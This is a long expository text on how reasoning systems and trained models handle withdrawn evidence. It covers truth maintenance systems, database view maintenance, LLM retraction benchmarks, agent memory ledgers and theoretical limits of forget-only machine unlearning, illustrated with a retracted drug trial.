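Doyle's program stores a node for each statement, along with the justifications that the problem solver has reported for it. De Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, describes the simplest kind of justification as two lists of other nodes, an in-list and an out-list. The program labels every node "in" or "out" under these rules:

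1. A justification is valid if every node on its in-list is in and every node on its out-list is out.
2. A node is in if at least one of its justifications is valid. Otherwise it is out.
3. A node may not support itself through a circle of justifications.

A statement that is "out" lacks support, but it isn't necessarily false. The out-list lets the program make assumptions that hold unless there is evidence against them. In the drug example, the program can trust trial A as long as "the journal has retracted trial A" is out.

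| Statement | Justifications | Before the retraction | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The journal has retracted trial A | The journal's notice, once it appears | Out | In |
| Trial A is reliable | The journal published it and has not retracted it | In | Out |
| The drug lowers blood pressure | Trial A is reliable; or trial B is reliable | In | In |
| The drug causes no drowsiness | Trial A is reliable | In | Out |
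| Drivers may take the drug | The drug causes no drowsiness, and drivers may take drugs without that effect | In | Out |

When the notice appears, the program labels the first statement "in". This invalidates the only justification for trusting trial A, so the program labels that node "out" and checks everything that trial A supported. The claim about blood pressure stays "in" because trial B also supports it. The claim about drowsiness has no other valid justification, so it goes "out", along with the advice to drivers that depended on it.

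Under AGM revision, someone had to decide separately to give up the finding, whereas with an out-list the notice itself triggers the change. If the journal later reinstated the trial, the program could restore the old labels from the stored justifications without repeating the reasoning.

The rule against circles is needed when a conclusion seems to support its own source. Suppose the record also contains the reverse inference, that the drug presumably causes no drowsiness because drivers may take it. With trial A gone, labeling both claims in would satisfy the other two rules, since each claim would justify the other. The program has to label both out, because neither leads back to independent evidence. If trial B had found that patients' reactions were no slower, the claim that the drug causes no drowsiness would have had a justification outside the circle and stayed in. The recorded justifications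 are enough to distinguish these cases, which DUMIC's minimum cut could not do using the model's confidence.

Out-lists can also leave a node without a stable label. This happens when the node's only justification requires that same node to be out, and de Kleer warns that such loops can keep the program running forever. McAllester reports that most practical applications do without out-lists. Without them, a program can label everything in time proportional to the size of the record if each recorded rule is a simple clause. Someone has to remove the premise "trial A is reliable" by hand, but the program still finds everything that depended on it. A computer can easily store such a record, though Harman thought people could not spare the storage.

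### Storing every sufficient set of assumptions

De Kleer wanted to diagnose faulty electronic circuits, which meant comparing several incompatible guesses about which component had failed. Doyle's program can hold only one consistent set of beliefs at a time. De Kleer's assumption-based system instead labels each statement with the sets of assumptions that are sufficient for it. He calls each set an environment. A statement's label has to meet four conditions:

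- The statement follows from every environment in the label.
- Every consistent set of assumptions from which it follows contains one of those environments.
- No environment contains another one in the same label.
- No environment leads to a contradiction.

Let A and B be the assumptions that each trial is reliable, and G the general rule about drugs and driving. The labels are then:

| Statement | Sufficient sets of assumptions |
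|---|---|
| The drug lowers blood pressure | {A}, {B} |
| The drug causes no drowsiness | {A} |
| Drivers may take the drug | {A, G} |

After the retraction, assumptions B and G remain. A statement still holds if at least one of its sets contains only remaining assumptions. The claim about blood pressure has such a set, {B}, so it still holds, but the other two statements don't. The program doesn't have to relabel anything, and the same table shows what would happen if the journal retracted trial B instead, or both trials.

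Unlike fixed attribution scores, the label {A}, {B} correctly predicts both the effect of removing one trial and the effect of removing both.

The disadvantage is that labels can become enormous. Suppose a guideline's recommendation depends on ten findings, and two trials independently support each finding. Doyle's program would store 21 justifications, 20 from trials to findings and one from the findings to the recommendation. De Kleer's would store a separate environment for each way of choosing one trial per finding, or 2¹⁰ = 1,024 environments. With 30 findings, Doyle's would store 61 justifications and De Kleer's more than a billion environments.

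Provan (1988) found that the work of computing minimal supports grows exponentially with the number of assumptions for almost all Boolean expressions. An alternative method needs time and storage that grow only in proportion to the record. McAllester's reason for computing minimal supports anyway is that labels stay small in some applications, where looking up a ready-made answer is faster than relabeling. Engineers looking for a fault may also want the minimal sets themselves.

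Doyle's approach seems the better choice for withdrawn data, because a developer only has to handle the retractions that actually happen. There are far too many groups of documents to list their joint effects in advance, but the developer can work out the effect of any group from the stored steps when it is needed.

### Deleting too much, then restoring the rest

The same problem arises in databases that store tables derived from other tables. *A Differential Datalog Interpreter* (2023) explains that retracting a fact is much harder than adding one, because a derived entry may have several derivations. *Maintaining Views Incrementally* (Gupta, Mumick and Subrahmanian, 1993) proposed keeping a count of the derivations for each entry. When a source is removed, the program lowers the counts of the entries derived from it and deletes any entry whose count reaches zero. The count for the claim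 about blood pressure would drop from two to one, so the claim would be kept.

Counting fails if claims support each other in a circle. With trial A gone, the finding about drowsiness and the advice to drivers would each still have a count of one, so both would survive with no evidence behind them. *Optimised Maintenance of Datalog Materialisations* (2017) describes a method that avoids this, called delete/rederive:

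1. Delete every entry that depends on the withdrawn fact, directly or through other entries, even if it has other support.
2. Restore each deleted entry that still follows from what remains.
3. Work out what follows from the restored entries, and continue until nothing new appears.

After trial A's retraction, the program would delete all three claims about the drug, then restore only the one about blood pressure. A later variant looks for another derivation before deleting an entry, which can avoid deleting entries it would then have to restore.

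Delete/rederive needs no stored justifications because it can find them again from the database's explicit list of rules, which a language model lacks. Retraining is the extreme version of the same procedure, since it deletes everything the model knew and derives it again from the remaining documents.

### Revising with the evidence in view

A truth maintenance system must be given the dependencies, but a language model with the evidence in its prompt might be able to work them out. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested this on ten open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion weights.

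In their simplest task, the model has to choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. Suppose the scores are 7 for A, 9 for B and 5 for C, and B has priority. The model chooses B. The researchers then withdraw the statement that B has priority and repeat the question, with the earlier conversation still in the prompt. B is still the right answer because it has the highest score. In other versions, another candidate has the highest score, so the answer should change.

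The researchers adapted three existing benchmarks in the same way. The questions in bAbI are about where a person is after a series of movements, and those in FOLIO and ProofWriter are about whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Before withdrawal | Answer should stay | Answer should change | Should stay, with brief reasoning | Should change, with brief reasoning |
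|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 100.0 | 46.7 | 93.1 | 74.5 | 91.8 |
| bAbI | 76.1 | 64.5 | 56.4 | 79.8 | 80.1 |
| FOLIO | 63.1 | 30.9 | 81.3 | 53.5 | 80.9 |
| ProofWriter | 52.7 | 28.6 | 42.3 | 41.2 | 58.4 |

In the candidate task, every model had answered correctly at first, so the fall to 46.7% must come from the withdrawal. The models often dropped a conclusion when it lost just one of its supports. Letting them write a brief reason before answering helped a good deal, but they still got about a quarter of these cases wrong. In some of the written reasons, the model compared only the other two candidates after one lost priority, which suggests that it treated the loss of a reason for choosing someone as a reason against choosing them.

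Individual models differed widely from the average. Qwen3-14B kept the right candidate in only 17.1% of cases, while Llama-3.1-8B did so in 91.1% and also changed its answer correctly in 96.8% of the cases where it should. Language models can therefore do this task, and size does not explain which ones succeed. The test included none of the strongest models of 2026, which may do much better.

The other tasks are harder to interpret. In FOLIO and ProofWriter, whenever the answer should change, the correct new answer is "Unknown", so a model that chooses "Unknown" too readily would seem good at revising its answers and bad at keeping them. In bAbI, the answer stays the same when the withdrawn report was out of date or about someone else, so these cases don't test whether the model can find alternative support. The candidate task does test this, as do some ProofWriter cases, such as one in which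 Anne is quiet both because she is blue and because she is kind.

Earlier benchmarks would not have revealed the problem. Park and colleagues point out that ReviseQA removes premises only when the answer should change, and that DeltaLogic treats the answer as unknown after any removal of support. A model that dropped every conclusion as soon as one of the premises supporting it was removed would do well on such cases.

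The researchers tried two remedies with five of the models. When the answer should stay the same, instructions to judge from the remaining evidence raised accuracy by an average of 3.2 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for general advice to answer carefully. Fine-tuning on examples of a task produced average gains of 31.5 to 53.2 points on that task. But an adapter trained on the candidate task raised accuracy on the other three by 2.0 to 6.0 points. The models may have learned the patterns of each task more than a general way to check what support is left.

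When the evidence is in a prompt, a program can avoid the difficulty by deleting the withdrawn premise and the model's first answer, then asking the question again in a new conversation. This is equivalent to retraining from scratch, and it requires the model to generate one extra answer. The model still has to reason correctly from what remains, but nothing in the prompt now depends on the withdrawn premise.

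### Agent memories with reasons attached

Starting a new conversation does not remove a conclusion that the model has already saved elsewhere. AI agents, which carry out long tasks using tools, often keep notes from one session to the next. A note that drivers may take the drug could outlast the conversation in which the agent read about trial A. Almeida and Casals argue that the belief revision programs of the 1970s and 1980s hold practical lessons for today's agents because those programs had to run on limited computers. Several systems from 2026 borrow from those programs.

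In *The Value of Memory in Language Agents*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) calculate the value of selective revision in a small example. An agent manages two projects and a joint release that needs both. One project requires a finished piece of software and the other requires a valid audit receipt, and each condition holds half the time. A wrong decision carries a loss of 1/4 for either project and 1/2 for the release. The agent's notes are correct until a notice invalidates any audit receipt.

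| What the agent does with its notes | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Leaves them unchanged | 1/4 |
| Clears both conditions | 1/8 |
| Clears only the audit receipt | 0 |

If the agent clears both conditions, in half the cases it will repeat software work it had already finished. To clear only the right one, it needs information about which plans depend on the receipt.

*Toward a Compositional Knowledge Architecture for a Shared Organizational Cortex* (Miracle, Georgiou and colleagues, 2026) adapts Doyle's method to the documents of a whole organization. Its system extracts single statements from each document and separately stores "Claims", which are conclusions that no single statement implies. Each Claim has one or more alternative justifications. When someone withdraws a document, the program reviews each dependent Claim after reviewing everything that Claim rests on. A Claim with no surviving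 justification becomes "retracted" and disappears from search results. If someone restores the document, the Claim becomes "proposed", and a person has to accept it again. The program rejects any new justification that would make a Claim rest on itself.

In the published search results, the full system scored 0.081 higher than searching the extracted statements alone, on a 0-to-1 measure of how well the ten highest-ranked results are ordered. This is a useful gain, but it does not show how well the system handles withdrawals.

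Copied claims would be a problem for this design. When a new statement agrees with an existing Claim, the system can add it as another justification. If the organization's files included the patient leaflet, the leaflet's advice to drivers could become a second justification for the Claim that gives the same advice. The Claim would then survive the retraction of trial A, unless someone had recorded that the leaflet took its advice from the trial.

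### How much a missing link matters

Kumar, Lagun and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearch*, measured the effect of such gaps. Their system, a ledger for AI research agents, records which experiments support each claim and which sentences of a manuscript rest on each claim. It stores sufficient sets of evidence, much like de Kleer's labels, and decides whether a claim still stands as follows:

claim stands ⇔ (every item in at least one sufficient set stands) and (every required item stands)

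With a complete record, the ledger correctly identified the claims to withdraw in all 815 simulated revisions. A simpler record, which treated each piece of evidence as sufficient by itself, found only 20.5% of those claims. A program that flagged everything downstream of a change found every claim that had lost its support, but it also flagged 30.3% of the claims that still had another sufficient set of evidence. Because the researchers deliberately included cases that the simpler record could not represent, these figures illustrate the types of error better than their frequency in practice.

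The researchers also ran programs in the style of Doyle's and de Kleer's. Both matched the reference answers on all 3,600 events, including those on damaged records. For this comparison, the reference answers were those that followed from the record as it stood. Working out what to revise is therefore the easy part, and success depends on whether the record is correct.

Small errors in the record caused the ledger to allow many manuscript sentences that it should have blocked. The table shows how many it allowed.

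| Error in the record | Unsupported sentences that passed |
|---|---|
| 5% of true links missing | 17.2% |
| 10% of true links missing | 24.2% |
| 10% false links added | 23.4% |
| 30% false links added | 61.2% |

Missing links have such a large effect because one gap can break a whole chain. If a sentence depends on a withdrawn experiment through four links, and each has a 5% chance of being missing, there is about a 19% chance that the withdrawal never reaches the sentence. False links do harm by giving a claim alternative support that it doesn't have, as the leaflet would.

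Kumar and colleagues also tested the ledger on 13 real corrections to scientific software. In every case, the affected claim lost its support and regained it after they recorded the corrected result. However, they entered the dependencies themselves. How well an AI agent would record them during its own research is unknown, and the ledger cannot infer a dependency that nobody entered.

Speed is less of an obstacle. With 100,000 linked sets of records, one revision took about 65 seconds on a laptop. Following the dependencies took 0.2 seconds, and tasks such as checking and rewriting the entire ledger took most of the rest.

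### Finding dependencies after the fact

An agent can also look for missing dependencies when something changes. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that leaves a team and returns after the others have changed the plan. Some updates explicitly replace an old note, while others invalidate it only by implication. For example, if the team changes its destination, an earlier train recommendation becomes useless even though no later message mentions the train.

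TRACE first removes notes that an update explicitly replaces or revokes. It then has a language model search the updates for events that might have undermined the remaining notes, and a second check decides whether each event did. TRACE restores the agent's private notes only if the shared information they came from is still valid. This rule is a small dependency record, and it retracts private conclusions along with their source.

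In one test, TRACE kept 92.6% to 98.3% of the valid information and rejected 98.4% to 99.5% of the invalid information, depending on the model. Clearing the memory removed all the invalid information, but also all the valid information. When updates included explicit replacements, TRACE had no consistent advantage over ordinary storage.

On the benchmark for implied changes, the most relevant one here, TRACE scored 52.3% with a Qwen model, compared with 30.0% for the best of the methods that use fewer tokens. With Gemini 3 Flash, it scored 88.8%, compared with 70.3%. TRACE used about 2.3 times as many tokens. CUPMem, which works out the consequences of each change when it stores the change, scored 80.6% on a smaller set of cases with Qwen, compared with 58.9% for TRACE, but used about four times as many tokens as TRACE. Dependencies can thus be reconstructed to some extent, but the more accurate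 method uses far more tokens, and both methods still miss many cases.

### What remains in the weights

All these systems revise stored text. If a model was trained on trial A's report, its weights can still favor the answer "drivers may take the drug" after that claim is marked as unsupported in the ledger. In the invented figures used so far, the model would affirm the claim with probability 0.84 when someone asks without consulting the ledger.

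A developer could check the model's answers against the ledger before users see them. Kumar and colleagues release a manuscript only if every sentence that the ledger links to a claim still has support. Someone has to create those links, because the ledger does not divide text into claims. For a chatbot, another program would have to match each sentence in an answer to the right entry, including sentences that paraphrase a claim or only imply it. This check would filter only the model's output, so anyone who obtained the weights could run the model without it.

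The weights can also corrupt the record if the model writes the justifications. Suppose a model that trained on trial A reads the report of trial B and concludes that drivers may take the drug. It may cite trial B because it has just read that report, although the conclusion came from its training. If the journal then retracts trial A, the record won't link the conclusion to it, and the conclusion will stand. A checker could test whether trial B's report implies the conclusion and would find that it doesn't. But Miracle and colleagues designed their Claims to go beyond any single source, so a checker would have to judge whether several sources together justify a Claim. If the checker is a language model with the same training data, it may make the same mistake.

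An external record works best for documents that the model never trained on. Models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data could still reason with the missing facts when a prompt supplied them. A developer could leave clinical trials out of the training data, keep them in a searchable store, and record every conclusion that an agent draws from them. To withdraw trial A, the developer would delete its document and use the record to find the conclusions that depend on it. As with removable experts, the developer would have to decide before training which documents to keep separate. Any scientific paper might be retracted, so a developer who wanted full protection would have to keep the whole scientific literature out of the weights, along with the reviews, leaflets and news stories that repeat its findings.

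## Do trained models face the same burden of tracking as people?

Harman thought people should not try to track their reasons, because human memory has better uses. Computer scientists have calculated how much memory the equivalent task takes for some simple learning programs. They compare how much information a program must keep about its training data to handle later deletions correctly with how much it keeps anyway.

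The question is simplest for forget-only unlearning, where the algorithm receives only the trained model and the examples to delete. Plain gradient ascent works this way. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, prove that for some learning programs no forget-only algorithm can match retraining.

### The same answer from different evidence

Suppose a program collects reports of doses at which a sedative made patients drowsy. It stores only the lowest reported dose and predicts drowsiness at that dose and above. Two clinics use the program.

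| | Clinic 1 | Clinic 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Doses that made a patient drowsy | 20, 25 and 60 mg | 20, 55 and 60 mg |
| Stored dose | 20 mg | 20 mg |
| Stored dose after retraining without the 20 mg report | 25 mg | 55 mg |

When the patient who took 20 mg withdraws the report, the unlearning algorithm at both clinics receives a stored dose of 20 mg and a request to delete a report of 20 mg. Because the inputs are identical, it has to respond the same way at both clinics, although the right answers differ. If it chooses at random, it will still be wrong at least half the time at one of the clinics.

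With more possible datasets the odds get worse. If the next-lowest dose could be any of K values, there is at least one dataset for which the algorithm is right with probability 1/K or less. In terms of the (ε, δ) definition of unlearning, this means

ε ≥ ln K + ln(1 − δ)

For 1,024 possible values and δ = 0.01, ε is at least 6.9, so the probabilities under unlearning and retraining can differ by a factor of about 1,000. Radić and colleagues prove a similar bound with a different measure of closeness. They also show that no fixed limit on ε holds for every dataset, even for a single deletion, when the training method is a standard one that separates two groups of points by the widest possible gap.

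The stored dose does not record the alternative support for a prediction. Before the deletion, the program predicts at both clinics that 40 mg causes drowsiness. After it, the program should keep this prediction at Clinic 1, where the 25 mg report still supports it, and drop it at Clinic 2. But the program discarded the 25 mg report during training because a report of drowsiness at 20 mg had made it redundant.

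The problem extends beyond programs that store a single number. Radić and colleagues consider any program that picks the rule with the fewest errors, when a few examples are enough to single out each possible rule. They build datasets with so many copies of some examples that the program picks the same rule whatever the few other examples are. Once someone deletes the copies, the program's choice depends on the other examples, which cannot be inferred from the old rule. A journal that retracts a large batch of fabricated trials could create a similar situation.

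### How much would the program have to keep?

Radić and colleagues also calculate how much information the stored model must contain if forget-only unlearning is to succeed. For the program that stores the lowest positive point, the bound is

information kept ≥ m × log₂(N/n)

where n is the number of examples, N is the number of positions they could occupy, and m is the largest number of examples that anyone may delete at once. The bound applies to a particular random arrangement of the data and requires n to be at least 2m. The ordinary program keeps log₂(N/n) bits. If N/n is 1,024, that is 10 bits, while exact support for up to 100 deletions takes at least 1,000.

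To see where these figures come from, suppose the positions are divided into blocks of 1,024, with one report placed at random in each block. Stating where the lowest report lies within its block takes 10 bits. After one deletion the right answer may be the second report, after two deletions the third, and so on. To cover 100 deletions, the model needs the positions of another 100 reports, at 10 bits each. If there are 200 reports in total, those 100 positions make up half of all the information in the data.

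Allowing mistakes reduces the requirement, but not by much. If the unlearned model may differ from the retrained one with probability β, the bound becomes

information kept ≥ m × [log₂(N/n) − β log₂(N/n − 1) − h(β)]

where h(β) = −β log₂ β − (1 − β) log₂(1 − β). In the same example, an error rate of 10% still requires about 853 bits, and an error rate of 50% requires about 400.

In another of their examples, the ordinary model contains no information about the data. Ridge regression fits coefficients to data while a penalty keeps them close to zero. Suppose it scores each drug from reports marked +1 or −1. One drug has one report of each kind and another has three of each, so both score 0. If someone withdraws a positive report about each drug, and the penalty is 1, the scores should become −1/2 and −1/6. You can't tell from the original zeros which drug had more evidence behind it. For 800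 examples arranged in a similar way, supporting single deletions exactly takes about 158 bits of information, and the ordinary model contains none.

### Giving the record to the contributors

*Ticketed Learning-Unlearning Schemes* (Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues, 2023) proposes keeping part of the information needed for unlearning outside the model, with the people who supplied the data. After training, each contributor receives a small encrypted "ticket" and must submit it with any deletion request.

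In the sedative program, each ticket can name the next dose up. At Clinic 1, the ticket for the 20 mg report contains "25 mg" and the ticket for the 25 mg report contains "60 mg". If the patient who reported 20 mg withdraws, the program reads that patient's ticket and moves to 25 mg. If the patient who reported 25 mg withdraws at the same time, the program follows both tickets to 60 mg. The clinic still stores only one dose. When several patients report the same dose, the tickets must also show whether any of those reports remain.

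A more general scheme works whenever a program can summarise parts of the data separately and then merge the summaries. For instance, it can find the lowest dose in a dataset by comparing the lowest doses in two groups. With eight examples, the ticket for the fifth contains summaries of examples 1 to 4, of example 6, and of examples 7 and 8. Merging these gives the summary of everything except example 5. The number of summaries in each ticket grows only with the logarithm of the number of examples.

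Tickets spread the burden, but the total stored still grows with the number of examples. Ghazi and colleagues prove that for any class with at least two possible rules, either the tickets or the central record must grow with the dataset. Contributors must also know that they are contributing. A journal could keep a ticket for every paper it publishes, but someone whose blog post a developer copied from the web would have no ticket to return. Nobody has a short, mergeable summary of what a language model learns from a document, either.

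### A different learning rule needs a smaller record

How much a program must store also depends on how it learns. Ghazi and colleagues describe a program that finds a dose threshold by binary search. It uses no tickets and needs far less information. Suppose it first tries 64 mg and misclassifies three patients who became drowsy on less. It then tries 32 mg, which fits every report, and stops. It stores the number of errors at each step, here 3 and 0. If those three patients withdraw, the program reduces the first count to zero and returns the threshold to 64 mg, where retraining would also have stopped.

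For the earlier example, with 200 reports and 204,800 positions, this record takes about 160 bits and handles any number of deletions. The program that stores the lowest dose needs at least 1,000 bits to handle 100 deletions. These figures are consistent because the two methods produce different thresholds. Many thresholds fit the reports equally well, and binary search finds one that depends less on the exact position of any single report. This method works only if some threshold fits all the data.

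A small change in the answers a program may give can matter just as much. In another case that Ghazi and colleagues study, exactly one position is positive, and the program has to name a position that fits the data. The central record then has to grow in proportion to the number of positions. If the program may also answer that no position is positive, the record grows only with the logarithms of the number of positions and the number of examples.

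Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan (2025), in *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms*, reduce the burden with a program for linear classification that learns only from selected examples, so it has less to undo. However, they also relax the standard, because their guarantee protects against someone who can see only the data that the system has stored, instead of all the data that remains after the deletion. Skipping redundant examples could also make retraction worse. If a program skipped trial B because trial A had already shown that the drug lowers blood pressure, it would have no support for that claim once the journal retracted trial A.

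### Easy to learn, hard to unlearn

Simple rules can still require a large record. *The Space Complexity of Learning-Unlearning Algorithms* (Cherapanamjeri, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studies a program that only has to answer whether any rule of a given kind fits all the examples that remain. The paper relates the storage this takes to the eluder dimension, which is the length of the longest sequence of labelled examples in which the earlier ones never determine the next one's label.

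For dose thresholds, such a sequence can be very long. Learning that 1 mg does not cause drowsiness leaves open whether 2 mg does, learning that 2 mg does not leaves open 3 mg, and so on through every possible dose. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that a central record needs at least on the order of

min(number of examples, eluder dimension)

bits. In their proof, a well-chosen series of deletion requests reveals, one by one, which examples in the sequence were in the dataset. The record must therefore contain enough information to reconstruct them.

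Adding examples takes much less memory. The program can keep its answer up to date as reports arrive by storing only the highest dose that left a patient alert and the lowest that made one drowsy. To handle arbitrary deletions, it needs a record that grows in proportion to the number of reports. The VC dimension, the usual measure of how hard a kind of rule is to learn, is only 1 for thresholds, so it is a poor guide to how hard that kind of rule is to unlearn. With tickets, a single bit of central memory is enough in this case.

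Limiting the number of deletions also helps, but the burden can still grow quickly. For rules that separate points in d dimensions with a flat boundary, handling k deletions takes at least on the order of dᵏ⁻¹ bits, even with tickets. With 100 dimensions and three deletions, that is 10,000 bits, up to a constant factor.

### The alternative support may be someone else's data

A program that can always produce the right answer after a deletion may reveal data from people who didn't request one. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a median. Suppose five patients' blood pressure fell by 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16 points, and a clinic publishes the median, 10. The patient with the largest fall then withdraws. If the clinic uses the lower of the two middle values, the new median is 7, which is another patient's exact result.

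Cohen and colleagues construct a case in which the original statistic can be private, so the leak can't be blamed on the statistic, as it could be with a median, which always reveals one value. The program publishes an approximate count of the values whose number of occurrences leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. An attacker contributes many copies of every value, always a multiple of three, then deletes two copies of each value in a chosen group. A value in that group now counts only if someone else also contributed it, so the published number reveals roughly how many of the group's values are in other people's data. By repeating this with many groups, the attacker can reconstruct almost all of the other people's data. In a refined version, the attacker needs to control only a tiny share of the data.

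These are simple statistics, and a language model's answers reveal far less about any one document. The risk hardly matters for published trials, since anyone can read the report of trial B. It matters more for private records, where retracting one person's data exactly requires information about other people.

### Do the proofs apply to language models?

No theorem of this kind yet covers large neural networks. The bounds apply to worst cases or deliberately difficult datasets, and they depend on the learning program. A program that stored its whole training set in its model could always compute the right answer from the model and the forget set, so no impossibility result can hold for every learning program.

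Large language models lie somewhere between that program and the one that stores a single dose. They memorise a good deal of their training data but cannot keep all of it. The model that Shi and colleagues trained on 1 trillion tokens has 7 billion weights, which take up about 14 gigabytes. At roughly four bytes of text per token, its training data would fill about 4 terabytes, nearly 300 times as much. Some information about the data must be lost, but not necessarily the information needed for a given deletion.

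The sedative example also relies on two datasets producing the same model, which is unlikely in a large network. Even if trial B barely changed a model's confidence that the drug lowers blood pressure, its report would probably affect other predictions, such as the number of patients in the trial. Radić and colleagues extend their impossibility result to models that are merely similar, but the result gets weaker as the models become easier to tell apart. They leave open whether an algorithm could use what large models have already memorised. Finding trial B's influence in the weights may be very hard even if it is there.

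The nearest evidence from language models comes from experiments in which Yu and colleagues varied the order of training. The material a model had learned last was usually the hardest to remove. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of the target responses by 14.9 when the model had learned them in the first of four stages, but by only 2.9 when it had learned them in the last. A forget-only algorithm can therefore go wrong because it lacks either the other data or the training history. Yu and colleagues did not attempt a proof for deep networks, whose theory they describe as still at an early stage.

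### Is this Harman's burden?

One argument that trained models face the same burden as people is that neither human memory nor a set of weights comes with a list of reasons. The sedative program also avoids clutter, as Harman advises, by discarding the 25 mg report as soon as a lower dose makes it redundant. This saves space during learning but makes it impossible to carry out a later retraction correctly. Harman relied on the everyday observation that people forget their reasons, whereas the loss can be proved for some programs.

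Unlike Harman's conscientious believer, a program does not always need a record of its reasons. The binary search program keeps a few error counts, which are neither examples nor arguments, and still retracts exactly what retraining would. To retract correctly, a program needs enough information to work out the new answer, which need not be a list of justifications. This makes trained models less similar to people, though perhaps only for simple rules. Nobody has found such a shortcut for the mixture of facts and skills in a language model.

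The main argument against the comparison is that a developer can keep the training data and retrain. At four bytes per token, a corpus of 20 trillion tokens takes up about 80 terabytes. If disks cost $30 per terabyte, memory, the resource that Harman thought people lacked, would cost the developer $2,400, compared with the earlier estimate of $26 million for retraining.

Unlike a physician, who cannot forget all of medicine and learn it again without trial A, a developer who has the data can retrain a model from random weights without that trial. One could object that this compares a person alone with a model that has an archive and a company behind it, but the difference would remain even if the physician kept files. The developer therefore cannot use Harman's argument from limited memory as an excuse.

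Harman's argument about priorities is harder to dismiss. A developer could say that $26 million has better uses than retracting one claim about one drug. This defence is reasonable for a single request but gets weaker as requests accumulate, because one training run can leave out any number of withdrawn documents, and developers train new models anyway. The burden on the developer is therefore mostly computing and delay, which makes it, in Millgram's terms, hard in practice but not in principle.

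Even if the developer keeps the corpus, someone still has to find out which documents in it, like the patient leaflet, took their claims from trial A. The people who wrote those documents may have forgotten their sources.

### When nobody can retrain

Trained models are much more comparable to people when the training data is unavailable. A developer may have deleted the data or lost the right to use it, and a company that adapts another developer's published model usually never had it. When a journal retracts trial A, such a company has the weights and can probably find the report, so it is in the forget-only position. If someone withdraws a private record instead, the company may have only the weights, without a copy of the record it is supposed to remove.

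Such a company can sometimes replace the missing data. It could find trial B in the medical literature and use that report to protect the claim about blood pressure during unlearning. Radić and colleagues describe methods that generate substitute data or approximate the missing information in other ways. A physician who had forgotten the basis for a belief would do much the same by checking other studies. This works for alternative support that is public, but it doesn't restore private data or reveal which of the model's other conclusions came from trial A. The company would have to guess that the advice to drivers needs checking, just as the physician would.

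A developer who has kept everything can retrain and release a corrected model, but if the original weights were published, the developer has no control over the copies that other people have already downloaded. Those people would have to learn of the correction and decide to switch, much as medical reviewers have to when a journal retracts a trial.

### Does the comparison require models to have beliefs?

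Harman wrote about beliefs, which language models may not have. In *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024), Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues distinguish being irrational from being arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, while a toaster is arational because standards of rationality don't apply to it.

Hofweber and colleagues test whether an internal state is a belief by asking what would make it defective. A belief is defective if it is false, whereas someone can falsely imagine being the head chef of a French restaurant without any defect. The states of a model trained only to predict text are defective when they lead to poor predictions, whether or not they represent the world correctly. By this test, such a model has no beliefs, even if it represents the world in some way, which the paper assumes for the sake of argument. Further training that rewards truthful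 answers can change this by giving the states a new purpose. Hofweber and colleagues admit that such training may reward only what human raters believe to be true. This seems a serious gap, since a rater who had read trial A would reward the advice to drivers.

The comparison with Harman doesn't depend on whether models have beliefs. The sedative program has none on anyone's account, and it still cannot determine where to move its threshold after a deletion. The retraining standard likewise refers only to the probabilities of a model's answers. Beliefs would matter if one wanted to criticise the model as irrational, as well as show that it doesn't match the retrained one.

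Even then, the criticism would be limited. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish norms for how beliefs should change over time from norms for how they should fit together at one time. They argue that the first kind does not yet apply to language models, because a model has nothing that counts as evidence, and because editing and fine-tuning are changes that other people make to it. The second kind applies to a model trained for truthfulness, however it reached its present state, so its remaining beliefs should still be coherent after unlearning.

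To apply this norm, one needs a measure of how strongly a model believes something. Hofweber and colleagues propose

credence in p = P(assent) / (P(assent) + P(dissent))

where the probabilities are those of answers such as "yes" and "no" when someone asks whether p is the case. The formula leaves out evasive answers, which makes it useful for unlearning. Suppose a model answers "yes" to the question about drivers with probability 0.63 and "no" with probability 0.21. If training then makes it refuse 92% of the time, with "yes" at 0.06 and "no" at 0.02, the probability of "yes" has fallen by more than nine-tenths, but the credence is still 0.75. The measure would not work for a model that could lie about what it believes.

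Checking for coherence can sometimes reveal that a model has kept a conclusion after the finding behind it was withdrawn. Suppose a model is certain that drivers must avoid any drug that causes drowsiness. Its credence that drivers may take the new drug should then be no higher than its credence that the drug causes no drowsiness. In the earlier invented example, the original model had credences of 0.84 in the advice and 0.90 in the finding, and the retrained model had 0.35 and 0.40, so both satisfy this condition. The unlearned model that kept the advice had 0.74 and 0.42, which violates it. A developer could notice this without retraining anything, but couldn't tell from coherence alone which credence should change, because lowering the advice to 0.35 would restore coherence and so would raising the withdrawn finding back to 0.90.
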